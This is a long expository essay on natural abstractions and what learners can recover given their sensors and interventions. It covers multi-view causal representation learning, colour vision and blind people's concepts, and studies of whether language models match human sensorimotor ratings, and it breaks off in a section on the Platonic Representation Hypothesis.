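What a learner can discover depends on how it can act as well as on its sensors. In the main example in *Abstractions are not Natural*, two systems observe the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera. The post says that if the second system lacked the concept of blue, the reason would obviously be its camera, so this would not be evidence against blue as a natural concept. But the post also allows both systems to explore and interact with the world. With some coloured glass, the second system could photograph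 the scene through red, green and blue filters and compare the results. James Clerk Maxwell demonstrated colour photography on this principle in 1861. If the system had coloured glass and still lacked the concept, its camera would not fully explain why.

Infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves and radio waves are also favourable cases for detection, because they are the same kind of radiation as visible light and affect ordinary matter. William Herschel discovered infrared in 1800 when a thermometer just beyond the red end of a spectrum of sunlight warmed up. The list contains only successes, because nobody can name a variable that no one has found a way to detect, so it shows that people can overcome some limits of their senses, but not that they can overcome nearly all of them.

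An agent also needs some reason to look for a latent. A comment on *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* gives the example of the genome shared by a species of tree. The genome is a natural latent over samples of the trees, because any moderately large sample is enough to estimate it and most of the trees are roughly independent given the sequence. Long before anyone could read the sequence, people worked out that something must carry the information that makes these trees so alike, so they knew the latent existed without knowing its value. The learner that reads N1 and N2 has no similar clue, because its two streams have nothing in common.

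A learner that has encountered a variable in one place can also have the concept of it in places where its value can't be measured. Some clouds of gas are so distant that the light they emit now will never reach the Earth, because the universe is expanding. No instrument here will ever measure their present temperatures, but people still have the concept of temperature because they have encountered it nearby.

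A natural variable is more likely to have a causal route to a detector. On AXRP, Wentworth says natural abstractions are mostly information that is relevant at a distance. Most details of a small part of the world disappear into noise as their effects spread, and only information that survives almost perfectly can matter far away. A natural latent leaves copies of that information in several places, so a detector only has to reach one of them.

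This advantage depends on where the copies are. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagines a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth accepts that different abstractions may apply in different directions. The episode is a natural abstraction within the cone of air that its signal crosses, but a fixed sensor outside both beams would receive neither signal and, unlike a person, could not move into a beam.

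### Natural for an observer, in the world, or on average?

One response to Soto's argument is to define naturalness relative to an observer, as Hu (2025) does in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*. Hu treats an agent's total experience as a string of data and its concepts as parts of that string, any one of which can be determined from the others. A simple example is three bits, one of which is the XOR of the other two. A way of dividing up experience is natural if describing the parts separately takes few extra bits.

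The strongest argument for this approach is that nobody has to choose observables on the agent's behalf. It also correctly predicts that the learner that reads N1 and N2 will not form the concept of L. Under this approach, differences in experience affect how much a speaker must say to convey a concept. Hu notes that a one-line dictionary entry is often enough to convey "horse" between English and Chinese speakers. For a culture that has never encountered horses, the speaker would have to describe the animal's anatomy and behaviour and how it differs from other animals.

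The main drawback of an observer-relative account is that, under it, we cannot say this learner is missing L. Faults in a sensor may also count as natural. A smudge on a lens appears in every photograph taken that day, and it may be all that two photographs of unrelated scenes have in common. In that case the smudge is a natural latent over the photographs, but it carries no information about the scenes.

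A world-relative account avoids both problems by judging naturalness over parts of the world, regardless of who observes them. One reader of Soto's post defends this view, arguing that the world limits which concepts are useful. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the reader imagines defining the centre of America as the point with half of the population on either side. Such a point exists, but it would be a poor concept because little depends on it. By contrast, almost any mind that modelled the world would end up with the concept of pressure.

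The strongest reason to prefer a world-relative account is that it can distinguish a poor concept from a good one that few people are in a position to form. Two other readers of the post disagree over a category that most people cannot observe closely. One compares it to whitebark pine, which grows as a sprawling shrub on exposed mountainsides and as an upright tree in milder places. Someone who looked only at shape would separate the shrubs from the trees, but anyone who examined more features would need the species to explain what the two forms have in common. The other reader replies that categories should fit what the people in the conversation can observe. That rule helps people communicate, but it doesn't change what the two forms share.

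A world-relative account still requires someone to choose the reference observables. Soto argues that this makes the definition circular. If a variable is natural because it has a large influence on other variables, we must first decide which other variables count, and there are always more ways to divide up the world. Locality and limited precision narrow the choice but do not settle it. A world-relative account also does not by itself imply that minds will converge. *Abstractions are not Natural* compares this to general relativity, which may be the correct way to think about gravity even though many intelligent agents will never come to believe it.

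In a footnote, Soto suggests a third possibility, averaging over observers. A natural abstraction would then be a property that is a good summary for most observers and goals. Of the three possibilities, this is the closest to the original hypothesis about a wide variety of minds, and researchers could test it by training many different systems and measuring how far their concepts agree. The post *Natural Abstraction* studies a simple version of the question, namely when agents with different goals would choose to keep the same information if they had to send it through a narrow channel.

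The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each observer. If nine in ten learners had sensor B and the rest had sensor A, N1 would be the better summary for most of them, although it is still a private detail of one region. Averaging over the animals alive in 1800 would likewise have given radio waves almost no weight, because no animal could detect them. Soto also accepts that an average would not be very useful if observers had very different abstractions, and he considers how much those abstractions converge to be the important open question.

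The world-relative account is the most useful for diagnosing a missing concept, as long as the researcher names the reference observables. This is because it allows L to be natural even when no learner in the population can determine it. An observer-relative account is still better for predicting which concepts a particular learner will form.

The choice matters in practice because people care about many variables they cannot observe directly. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper describes how its theorems could help. Suppose a person and an AI system make the same predictions about some future observables, and the AI then observes them. If the AI's latent mediates and the person's latent is redundant, the person could in principle work out their own latent's value from the AI's latent, without making the observations. But the reader adds that people often care about things that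 the observables from typical sensors do not come close to determining.

For example, a woman might tell her family on every call that she is well, whether or not she is. Her words and expression do not determine how she is, so the redundancy error over a recording of the calls is large and the theorems guarantee very little. If naturalness depended only on what her family could observe, her wellbeing might not count as a natural variable for them, even though it is what they want to know. Her wellbeing could still be natural over observables outside the calls, such as how she sleeps and how she gets on at work.

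## How do extra sensors and interventions change what can be recovered?

A thermometer would let the learner with the painted container determine the temperature. An extra sensor can also help when the observations already determine the variable. For example, the learner that observes region 1 as one of four arbitrary symbols can determine L from them, but has no reason to prefer L to N1 or L XOR N1.

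Suppose the learner also observes region 2, X2 = (L, N2), as four symbols of its own, and must convert each region's symbol into one bit so that the two bits always agree. The bit for region 1 cannot depend on N1, because N1 can change while region 2 stays the same. Likewise, the bit for region 2 cannot depend on N2. Two constants would also agree, so we require each bit to have as much entropy as possible. The only remaining solutions are L and its reverse.

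*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for continuous latent variables and any number of sensors.

### Finding what several views share

A *view* is what one sensor or type of data records about a situation. Yao and colleagues give the example of a patient who has several medical exams. An X-ray may show a broken bone, an MRI scan how the fracture affected nearby tissue, and a blood sample whether there is an infection.

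In this model, each view is a smooth, invertible function of some of the latent variables, so the view determines the values of those variables. The latent variables may influence one another, but almost every combination of their values must be possible. The views must also come from the same occasion, so an X-ray of one patient cannot be paired with a blood sample from another.

The *content block* of a set of views consists of the latents that affect every view. A learned representation *block-identifies* the content if it is a smooth, invertible function of the content block, so it contains all the information in the block and depends on nothing else. It may still mix the latents within the block. For example, if the block is a disc's size and brightness, w₁ and w₂ would be acceptable.

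To find the content, Yao and colleagues train a separate neural network, called an encoder, for each view. Each encoder g_k outputs a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each latent in the block. Training minimises

Σ E‖g_k(x_k) − g_k′(x_k′)‖ − Σ H(g_k(x_k))

The first sum runs over pairs of views and measures how far apart their encoders' outputs are on average. The second adds up the entropies of the outputs, which are highest when the outputs are spread evenly over the available range. The lowest possible total is zero, and an encoder that reaches it must block-identify the content for two reasons:

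1. The outputs must always agree. If the encoder for view 1 responded to a latent that does not affect view 2, that latent could change while view 2 stayed the same, and the outputs would sometimes differ. The outputs can therefore depend only on the content.
2. The outputs must be evenly spread. A smooth function that gave the same output for different values of the content would have to turn back on itself somewhere, and outputs would pile up at the turning point. The function must therefore be invertible.

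This version requires knowing the size of each block and using a separate set of encoders for every combination of views. Four views have 11 combinations of two or more, which would need 28 encoders in total. A second theorem needs only one encoder per view, plus switches that select the parts of each encoder's output that each combination shares. It also doesn't require knowing the block sizes, because the training objective rewards sharing as many latents as possible.

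### Four views of six latents

Yao and colleagues illustrate their results with four views of six latents:

| View | Latents that affect it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

All four views share latents 1 and 2. Views 1 and 2 share latents 1, 2, 3 and 5, and views 1 and 3 share latents 1, 2, 3 and 4. Three rules, which they call *identifiability algebra*, show what a learner can obtain by combining blocks that it has already identified:

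| Rule | Starting blocks | Result | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3} | None |
| Complement | {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2} | {3} | Latent 3 is independent of latents 1 and 2 |
| Union | {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 6} | All six | {1, 2}, {3, 5} and {4, 6} are mutually independent |

The intersection rule follows from the main theorem if we treat the two blocks as new views and look for what they share. The complement rule needs independence because the learner must decide what counts as the rest of the block. Suppose the shared block contains a person's height and the larger block contains height and weight. A learner that removes everything related to height could be left with the person's weight percentile among people of the same height, as in Darmois's construction. This percentile is the same as weight, up to a change of scale, only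 if height and weight are independent.

With the union rule, the two starting blocks already contain all the information about the six latents. The extra assumption is needed only to combine the blocks into one without duplicating latents 1 and 2.

If each of latents 3 to 6 is independent of latents 1 and 2, the learner can isolate all four. But it can't separate latents 1 and 2, because every view that contains one also contains the other. We could replace them with any invertible mixture and adjust every view's function to compensate. A fifth view affected by latent 1 but not latent 2 would solve this, even if it also depended on other latents, because latent 1 would be the only one that all five views shared.

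### How well does this work in practice?

Yao and colleagues first tested the four-view example with artificial data. When the latents were independent, the learned blocks explained nearly all of the variance in the shared latents and almost none of it in the other latents.

When the latents were correlated, latents 3 to 6 became partly predictable from the block that all four views share. The true values of latents 1 and 2 alone accounted for 32% to 71% of the variance in each of the other four, and the learned block gave similar figures, so this predictability does not mean that the encoders had failed to exclude latents 3 to 6.

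The results were weaker with images. In one test, the second view was an image that changed some of the factors behind the first. On a scale where 1 means that each coordinate tracks a single factor, the method scored 0.42 on one data set and 0.30 on another. An earlier method based on autoencoders scored 0.11 and 0.09.

Another test used three computer-generated images of an object that were supposed to differ only in the positions of the object and the spotlight. The learned representation predicted the object's type perfectly and accounted for 92% of the variance in the background colour. But it accounted for only 32% of the variance in the object's colour, less than 30% for each angle of rotation, and none for the spotlight's colour.

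According to the theorem, the encoders should recover all of these. Yao and colleagues suggest that the data partly explain why they did not. Each additional image was the closest match in a finite collection, so factors that were supposed to be identical often differed slightly. If so, the images may have determined the missing variables without giving the encoders exactly matching values.

### Are content blocks natural latents?

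Content blocks satisfy redundancy because each view in the set determines the content. The proof also shows that any other variable that a smooth function can compute from each view depends only on the content, so the content is the largest redundant variable, at least among variables that smooth functions can compute.

A learner can block-identify the content two views share even if that content does not mediate between them. Of views 1 and 2, latent 4 affects only the first and latent 6 only the second. If latent 4 influences latent 6, the views can remain dependent even when their shared content is known. They would then have no exact natural latent, but a learner could still recover the shared content.

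In another example, the content shared by all four views is only latents 1 and 2, although views 1 and 2 also share latents 3 and 5. Similarly, the three boxes of doughnuts had a size ratio in common but no natural latent.

Part of Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee still holds for a content block without mediation. Any latent that mediates between two views determines every redundant variable, including their content. But the content may not fully explain how the views are related, so one learner's content block need not determine everything another learner uses to predict one view from the other.

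### Latents in one view or in none

Suppose we add a seventh latent that affects only view 1. View 1 determines this latent because view 1's function is invertible, but an encoder trained to agree with the other views will discard it. If the seventh latent is independent of the others, the complement rule can isolate it. Otherwise it may remain mixed with them, although we could still use labels to decode it.

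If an eighth latent affects none of the views and is independent of the other latents, the views contain no information about it, and no training method can recover it. If it is correlated with the other latents, the views may partly determine it. For example, an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood sample do not measure a patient's hearing, but they may indicate the patient's age, and hearing tends to get worse with age.

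A new sensor that adds a second view sharing the seventh latent would help the learner isolate that latent, but would not reduce uncertainty about its value if view 1 already determined it. A new view would, however, reduce uncertainty about the eighth latent.

### When a view is not invertible

Sensor C reads L XOR N1, so it is not an invertible function of the two bits that affect it. Suppose a learner has sensor C and sensor B, which reads N1. The two readings together determine L, but they are independent fair bits, so they share no information. Encoders trained to give matching outputs for the two sensors could only output a constant, and a learner that kept only the information its sensors share would miss L.

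Invertibility can also fail for only some observations. If a passer-by blocks the disc in one photograph out of ten, the other nine may be enough to identify the model, but the blocked photograph still does not determine the size of its disc, however good the model is.

### What interventions add

Extra sensors help because some latent variables affect one sensor and not another. An *intervention* changes the process that generates one latent variable and leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

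Suppose a graphics program makes larger discs brighter. It picks a random size and sets the brightness to the size plus a random amount, both independent and normal with variance 1. The images determine both size and brightness. But a second program could start from the size and the *excess brightness* (brightness minus size) and produce exactly the same images.

Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, point out that a rival model can always replace the causal variables with the independent random inputs that generate them. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) shows that this ambiguity remains even if the learner assumes that each effect is a function of its cause plus independent noise. In that paper's experiments, training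 still tended to recover the causal structure, so a network does not necessarily learn a rival model.

Whether an intervention rules out the rival depends on what it does to the link between size and brightness. According to Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, a *perfect* intervention removes the influence of a variable's usual causes, although its value may still be random. An *imperfect* intervention changes the mechanism but keeps those causes. The correlations in the disc example are:

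| Change to the program | Size and brightness | Size and excess brightness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0 |
| Imperfect: the random amount is twice as variable | 0.45 | 0 |
| Perfect: brightness is random with variance 1, whatever the size | 0 | −0.71 |

The imperfect intervention does not rule out the rival, because the rival can explain the new images as a change in the variance of excess brightness alone. After the perfect intervention, excess brightness depends on size. A perfect intervention on one variable cannot make previously independent variables dependent, so the rival must be wrong.

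This argument assumes the learner knows that the intervention was perfect. The images alone would also fit a world in which excess brightness was the real variable and someone had made it depend on size.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that, with two latents, ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each latent are enough, provided that the original and altered mechanisms do not match in some finely tuned way. With any number of latents, two different perfect interventions on each are enough. The learner does not have to be told which latent each intervention changed, but it must be given the number of latents. The function that produces the observations must be invertible and stay the same throughout.

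No intervention can resolve the ambiguities in the latents' scale and order, which also remain with auxiliary variables. With interventions, though, the learner can reorder the latents only in ways consistent with which ones cause which. How strongly the latents influence one another is still the same in all the remaining solutions.

Other results relax these requirements. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) does not assume that the number of latents is known, and shows that recovering the causal graph among them takes at most one intervention on each latent. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) considers cases where the latents may not be fully separable, and shows how the causal graph determines which ones will stay mixed.

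In these theorems, an invertible function already determines the variables' values, so the theorems mostly concern which variables the learner should look for. When a sensor is not invertible, an intervention can change what the sensor's readings determine. If an experimenter holds N1 at 0, sensor C reads L directly. But no intervention on L helps a learner that has only sensor B, because B's readings are the same whatever happens to L.

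### Testing the methods on a real system

Most tests of these methods use artificial data that meet the method's assumptions. Researchers have also applied them to real data, as Wang and colleagues did with measurements from the Hardanger Bridge. But the true latent variables behind real data are usually unknown, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found them.

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) avoided this problem by collecting data from a real device with known inputs. The device is a tunnel with a coloured light at one end and a camera at the other. Between them are two polarisers, filters that can rotate to let more or less light through. A computer sets five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarisers. Other sensors measure the light at several points,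 the electric current the light source draws, and the polarisers' angles.

The amount of light reaching the camera depends on the difference between the two polarisers' angles, which is not enough to determine either one. But reflections from the polarisers' frames form a halo at the edge of the image that reveals each angle. To check that the images contained the necessary information, Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 labelled images. On new images, it accounted for 97.6% of the variance in the five inputs.

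They then tested one method from each of three families. They used the original code where possible, consulted two of the methods' authors, and searched over training settings. They repeated each test with data from a simulator that reproduced the tunnel's images and measurements without noise.

The first method, Contrastive CRL, uses interventions. It received 10,000 images from the ordinary system and 10,000 from an intervention on each of the five inputs. The average correlation between its learned variables and the true inputs was 0.89 on the simulated images but only 0.29 on the real ones. Gamella and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, because the method's implementation assumes that the same inputs always produce exactly the same image. Flickering light and camera errors break this assumption. A network trained with labels can still recover the inputs from the same images.

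They also tested the method of Yao and colleagues, using the images as one view and different sensors as the others. It recovered the colours by comparing the images with the measurements of light and current. This was surprising because different colour settings can produce similar measurements, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

When the method compared the images with the angle sensors, each of which measures one angle almost perfectly, the sensor encoders learned the angles but the image encoder did not. The same image encoder accounted for 99.3% of the variance in the angles when trained with labels, so the images contain enough information and the network is large enough to extract it. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the angles may be harder to find without labels because of how the images encode them, whereas the colours correspond to separate image channels. The method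 performed about the same on the simulated data, so noise does not explain the failure.

The third method, CITRIS, learns from a sequence of images with interventions over time and a record of which input each intervention changed. Each group of learned variables should predict its own input and no others. On average, the groups explained only 9% of the variance in their own inputs, but they explained up to 62% of the variance in inputs they were not supposed to represent. The learned variables therefore contained some of the information, but in the wrong groups. Results on simulated data were similar. Gamella and colleagues could not identify the cause. They also left out a step from the original paper that uses the true inputs to choose between trained models, because the true inputs would not be available in practice.

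Missing information was not the main problem for any of the three methods. Contrastive CRL depended on an assumption that did not hold for the real images. For the other two, the cause could be a wrong assumption, the network's design, the training procedure or too little data. Whether a theorem's assumptions held was also a poor predictor of success on this system, since the method of Yao and colleagues succeeded with the sensors that violated them and failed with the simplest sensors.

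The test covers only three methods, which Gamella and colleagues chose partly because working code was available. They also generated the causal relationships between the inputs by computer, so the experiment tests assumptions about how observations arise from latents but not about how real latents influence one another. They stress that a method that fails on such a simple system is likely to fail on more complicated ones, but that success would not guarantee success elsewhere.

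*CausalVerse* (2025) later provided realistic simulated images with known latents, in scenes ranging from single objects to several interacting agents. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the light tunnel data for a different task, predicting how the red light affects a sensor behind the polarisers when their angles are hidden. A model can predict this effect without recovering the angles, so success would not show that it had overcome the earlier failures.

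## What happens to concepts when a learner lacks a sense?

Human colour vision discards most of the physical detail in light. A light's spectrum is its power at each wavelength, and recording it every 10 nanometres across the visible range takes about 31 numbers. In daylight the eye reduces these to three, the responses of the L, M and S cones, which are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. Each response is a weighted sum of the power at each wavelength. Three sums cannot determine 31 numbers, so many different spectra produce the same three responses. Vision scientists call such lights *metamers*, and any two of them form an indistinguishable pair.

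A phone screen has only red, green and blue light sources, so it uses metamers to show yellow. Suppose, in simplified numbers, that one unit of red light gives an L response of 4 and an M response of 1, while one unit of green light gives an L response of 4 and an M response of 6. The S cones barely respond to red, green or yellow light.

| Light | L response | M response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of pure yellow | 8 | 7 |
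| 1 unit of red and 1 unit of green | 8 | 7 |
| 7 units of red | 28 | 7 |

The first two lights look the same to someone with all three cone types, but the third looks different. All three look the same to someone without L cones. A person with only two cone types, called a *dichromat*, confuses every pair of lights that a person with three confuses, provided the remaining cones are normal, and many other pairs too. Eye specialists use this to diagnose the condition by asking a patient to match a yellow light with a mixture of red and green. Most people accept only a narrow range of mixtures, but a red-green dichromat accepts any mixture once the brightness is right.

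According to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, red-green colour blindness affects around 8% of men and 0.6% of women of European origin. Most of them have three cone types, one with an unusual sensitivity, and only about 2% of men are dichromats, who have two cone types. People with the condition confuse some colours, such as red with brown or pink with grey, but they can still name colours. They can use brightness, the position of a traffic light, and what other people have told them about the colours of objects such as tomatoes. Cone responses combined with other knowledge may therefore determine a colour even when the cone responses alone do not.

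Differences that everyone misses can still matter. Two fabrics that match under shop lighting may look different in daylight, because their dyes reflect different wavelengths. People without instruments had no concept of a spectrum because of the limits of their eyes, not because spectra describe light poorly.

### What people born blind know about appearance

In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what blind and sighted adults knew about the appearance of animals. They tested 20 people who had been blind from birth and two groups of sighted people, one of 20 and one of 35. Participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially on everything except colour, though they differed on some details. Both groups considered elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but *Haptic Compensation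 in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that only the sighted judged bears larger than cows.

Kim and her colleagues found that blind and sighted people disagreed most about animals' colour, even though colour was the easiest feature for sighted people to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should know most about the features that are easiest to describe. The pattern of disagreement suggested that blind participants had inferred much of what they knew from the kind of animal and where it lives. For example, they might infer that a bat has the texture of a mammal and the shape of a bird. This works well for texture, because nearly all mammals have fur or hair, but knowing that an animal is a mammal doesn't help much in deciding whether it is grey or brown.

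The result does not show whether anyone had told the blind participants the animals' colours. A sighted person can easily say that an elephant is grey but rarely has a reason to. The participants may never have heard the colours of many of the animals, or they may have heard them and forgotten. Without a record of what people told them over their lives, we cannot say whether their observations determined the colours.

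In a second study, published in 2021, Kim, Bedny and colleagues distinguished knowing an object's colour from understanding how colour works. Blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to answer "yellow" for a banana or "red" for a stop sign. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely than two cars to have the same colour. They gave similar explanations for this and made similar predictions about objects they had never encountered. The colour of a banana comes from its biology and the colour of a stop sign from its purpose, while car buyers can choose any colour. Someone who knows this can work out which things share a colour without knowing what that colour is.

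People can learn other facts about colour only from testimony. No one can infer from touch that red resembles orange more than it resembles green, but according to *Consensus Paper*, many blind people know this and also know that colours form a circle. Conversation can even pass on arbitrary associations. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people who went blind early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, although less strongly than sighted people do.

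People can know a fact without using it to organise their concepts. Most blind participants in an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but did not use colour when sorting the same foods into groups. *Haptic Compensation* takes this as a sign that their knowledge of vision remains limited. Another possibility is that they had less use for colour. A blind shopper has to find tomatoes and choose the ripe ones by touch or smell, where a sighted shopper would use colour.

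Size and shape are easier to recover than colour because people can also learn them by touch if the object is within reach. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* describes an experiment in which participants acted out words in silence. Blind people gestured as often as sighted people for objects they could handle, but relatively less often for animals and for objects too large to handle. They also listed fewer perceptual features for animals. We would expect this if blind people use touch in place of vision where they can, since few people have handled animals such as rhinos.

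Some of the remaining differences concern fine detail within a category. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people differed more in their similarity judgements of particular birds and mammals, such as a crow and a dove, than of places, such as a swamp and a bay. But sighted people's judgements are not a neutral standard, because sighted people in industrialised societies tend to judge animals by how they look, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and ecology. It is an open question whether a blind and a sighted ornithologist would differ as much. Despite the differences in judgement, the brains of blind participants had areas specialised for living things.

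### Text as an indirect sensor

A language model trained only on text depends on testimony for everything. In its sensor map, the world affects a writer's senses and instruments, the writer forms beliefs, and then chooses what to report. Information about a variable can be lost at each stage, and later stages cannot restore it. If no writer has ever perceived or inferred a variable, text provides no information about it unless the variable affected the writing in some other way.

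Writers' choices about what to report can mislead a learner even when the writers perceive the variable perfectly. Suppose 90% of the bananas that people write about are yellow and 10% are green. Writers mention the colour of a yellow banana 1% of the time, because readers expect it, and the colour of a green one 30% of the time. The text then describes 0.9% of all bananas as yellow and 3% as green, so about 77% of the colours mentioned are green.

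A learner that knew how often writers mention each colour could correct for this. But the same text would appear in a world where 77% of bananas were green and writers mentioned both colours at the same rate of 3.9%. Reading more sentences of the same kind would not help, just as observing more orbits would not separate the Sun's mass from the gravitational constant. The learner needs another kind of sentence, such as "bananas turn yellow as they ripen".

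Real text has many such sentences, so this ambiguity is easy to resolve. Ambiguities are harder to resolve when they concern things that people rarely describe because everyone already knows them, such as how the back muscles move when someone lifts a chair. Most people who have lifted a chair could not describe this movement in much detail even if asked.

### How closely do language models match human ratings?

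Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* by asking language models to rate words from two existing collections of human ratings. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as *valence* (how good or bad what the word refers to is), emotional arousal and concreteness. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. The main comparison covered about 4,442 words.

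Xu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They ran each model four times with nearly the same instructions as the human participants. The models responded that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked how strongly human beings experience something instead of how strongly "you" do.

One analysis compared individual runs of a model with individual people. It counted the dimensions on which there was no good evidence that a model agreed with a person less than two people agree with each other:

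| Type of dimension | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or action | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

The other three models did not reach this standard on any sensory or motor dimension. Xu and colleagues suggest that motor experience was the hardest to recover either because people describe it less often, so text contains less about it, or because it depends more on having a body.

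The division had exceptions. GPT-4's ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.93 for valence and 0.91 for imageability (how easily a word brings an image to mind). But the correlations for touch (0.76) and for actions with the hand or arm (0.66) were higher than those for arousal (0.64) and for dominance (0.63), which is how much control a word makes people feel.

A second analysis compared how words relate to one another. For example, pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is more like noodles than roses when all the senses are considered. The two OpenAI models matched people almost as well on sensory relations as on non-sensorimotor ones, with average correlations differing by about 0.02. Their correlations were about 0.21 lower on motor relations. The Google models' correlations were more than 0.2 lower on both sensory and motor relations.

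### What visual training adds

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 learned only from text. Xu and colleagues checked whether the newer models improved most on the dimensions most strongly related to visual ratings. Imageability, for example, is strongly related to these ratings, while actions with the torso are hardly related to them. The strength of this relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26% in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2.

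GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in many other ways, and OpenAI has published few details about them, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of images. But a general improvement would not obviously favour the visual dimensions, so the larger gains there are some evidence that the images mattered. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see such comparisons as a way to separate what language and the senses contribute to concepts.

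However, Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performed comparably to GPT-4. If this result holds up, a model does not need images to reach GPT-4's level, and at least some of the gap between GPT-3.5 and human raters arose because GPT-3.5 failed to extract information that text already contained. The result is not conclusive, because DeepSeek-V3's training text may include writing by models that had learned from images.

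Training on images is not enough for good ratings either. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images, for one rating of one word at a time. Its ratings on the visual dimension had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, which is no better than guessing.

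### Does the gap come from the text or the models?

Wu and colleagues then *fine-tuned* GPT-4o-mini (trained it further) on human ratings of 2,358 English words on all 11 sensory and motor dimensions, and tested it on 1,572 other words. The match between the model's pattern of similarities among words and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. On seven of the 11 dimensions, the correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings rose above 0.8.

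The model was never given human ratings for the test words. It must have derived its ratings from information it already had about those words, with the training examples showing how to turn that information into ratings. Much of what the original model seemed to lack was therefore available to it, just as a few labelled discs are enough to decode size from w₁ and w₂.

Two further comparisons support this reading. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a version on Dutch words, and it reached 0.58 on the English test, although its training had covered only the six senses. Its match on motor similarities also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. Fine-tuning on 800 multiple-choice questions about perception barely improved the ratings of individual words. Learning to answer these questions did not teach the model to give numerical ratings, so a low score on one task is weak evidence that the information is missing.

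Fine-tuning helped least with taste, where the correlation rose only from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the human ratings, which are close to zero on taste for most words, so the model could learn little from the examples. The small gain therefore does not show that text leaves taste undetermined.

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, told text-only models to "see" or "hear" what a sentence describes. This made the models' internal representations more similar to those of networks trained on images or sound, although the instruction contained no information about any particular scene.

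GPT-4o-mini learned from images, so its success does not show that text alone determines the ratings. Success by a text-only model would show this, but failure would not show that text is insufficient, because another model might succeed on the same text. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes Xu and colleagues' findings as consistent with a limit due to missing senses, and notes that fine-tuning can improve performance substantially.

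The ratings are also much simpler than the experiences they describe. A model that rates both roses and lilies 4 out of 5 for smell may match the human average perfectly and still have no information about how the two smells differ. Text could therefore determine how strongly people associate a flower with smell but leave most of what it smells like undetermined. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested this finer knowledge.

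Xu and colleagues tested models from 2023. The leading systems of 2026 also train on images, so we should not use the study's figures to estimate how large the gap is today. The reasons for expecting a gap still apply to taste, smell and bodily movement, which images record only indirectly. For visual features, current models learn from images as well as from people's descriptions, so a failure to learn a visual concept is harder to attribute to missing observations.

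### Do language and vision models converge?

The ratings compare models with people, but we can also compare models that learned from text with models that learned from images. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) predicted that the two would converge. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects outside, with images and text as the shadows.

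Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to the picture's own caption. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, which would be about 0.01 by chance. It rose steadily as the language models improved, but reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten on average. They left open whether the remaining difference is noise or a major disagreement between the models.

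They also gave a theoretical argument about an idealised world made up of separate events. It relies on *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

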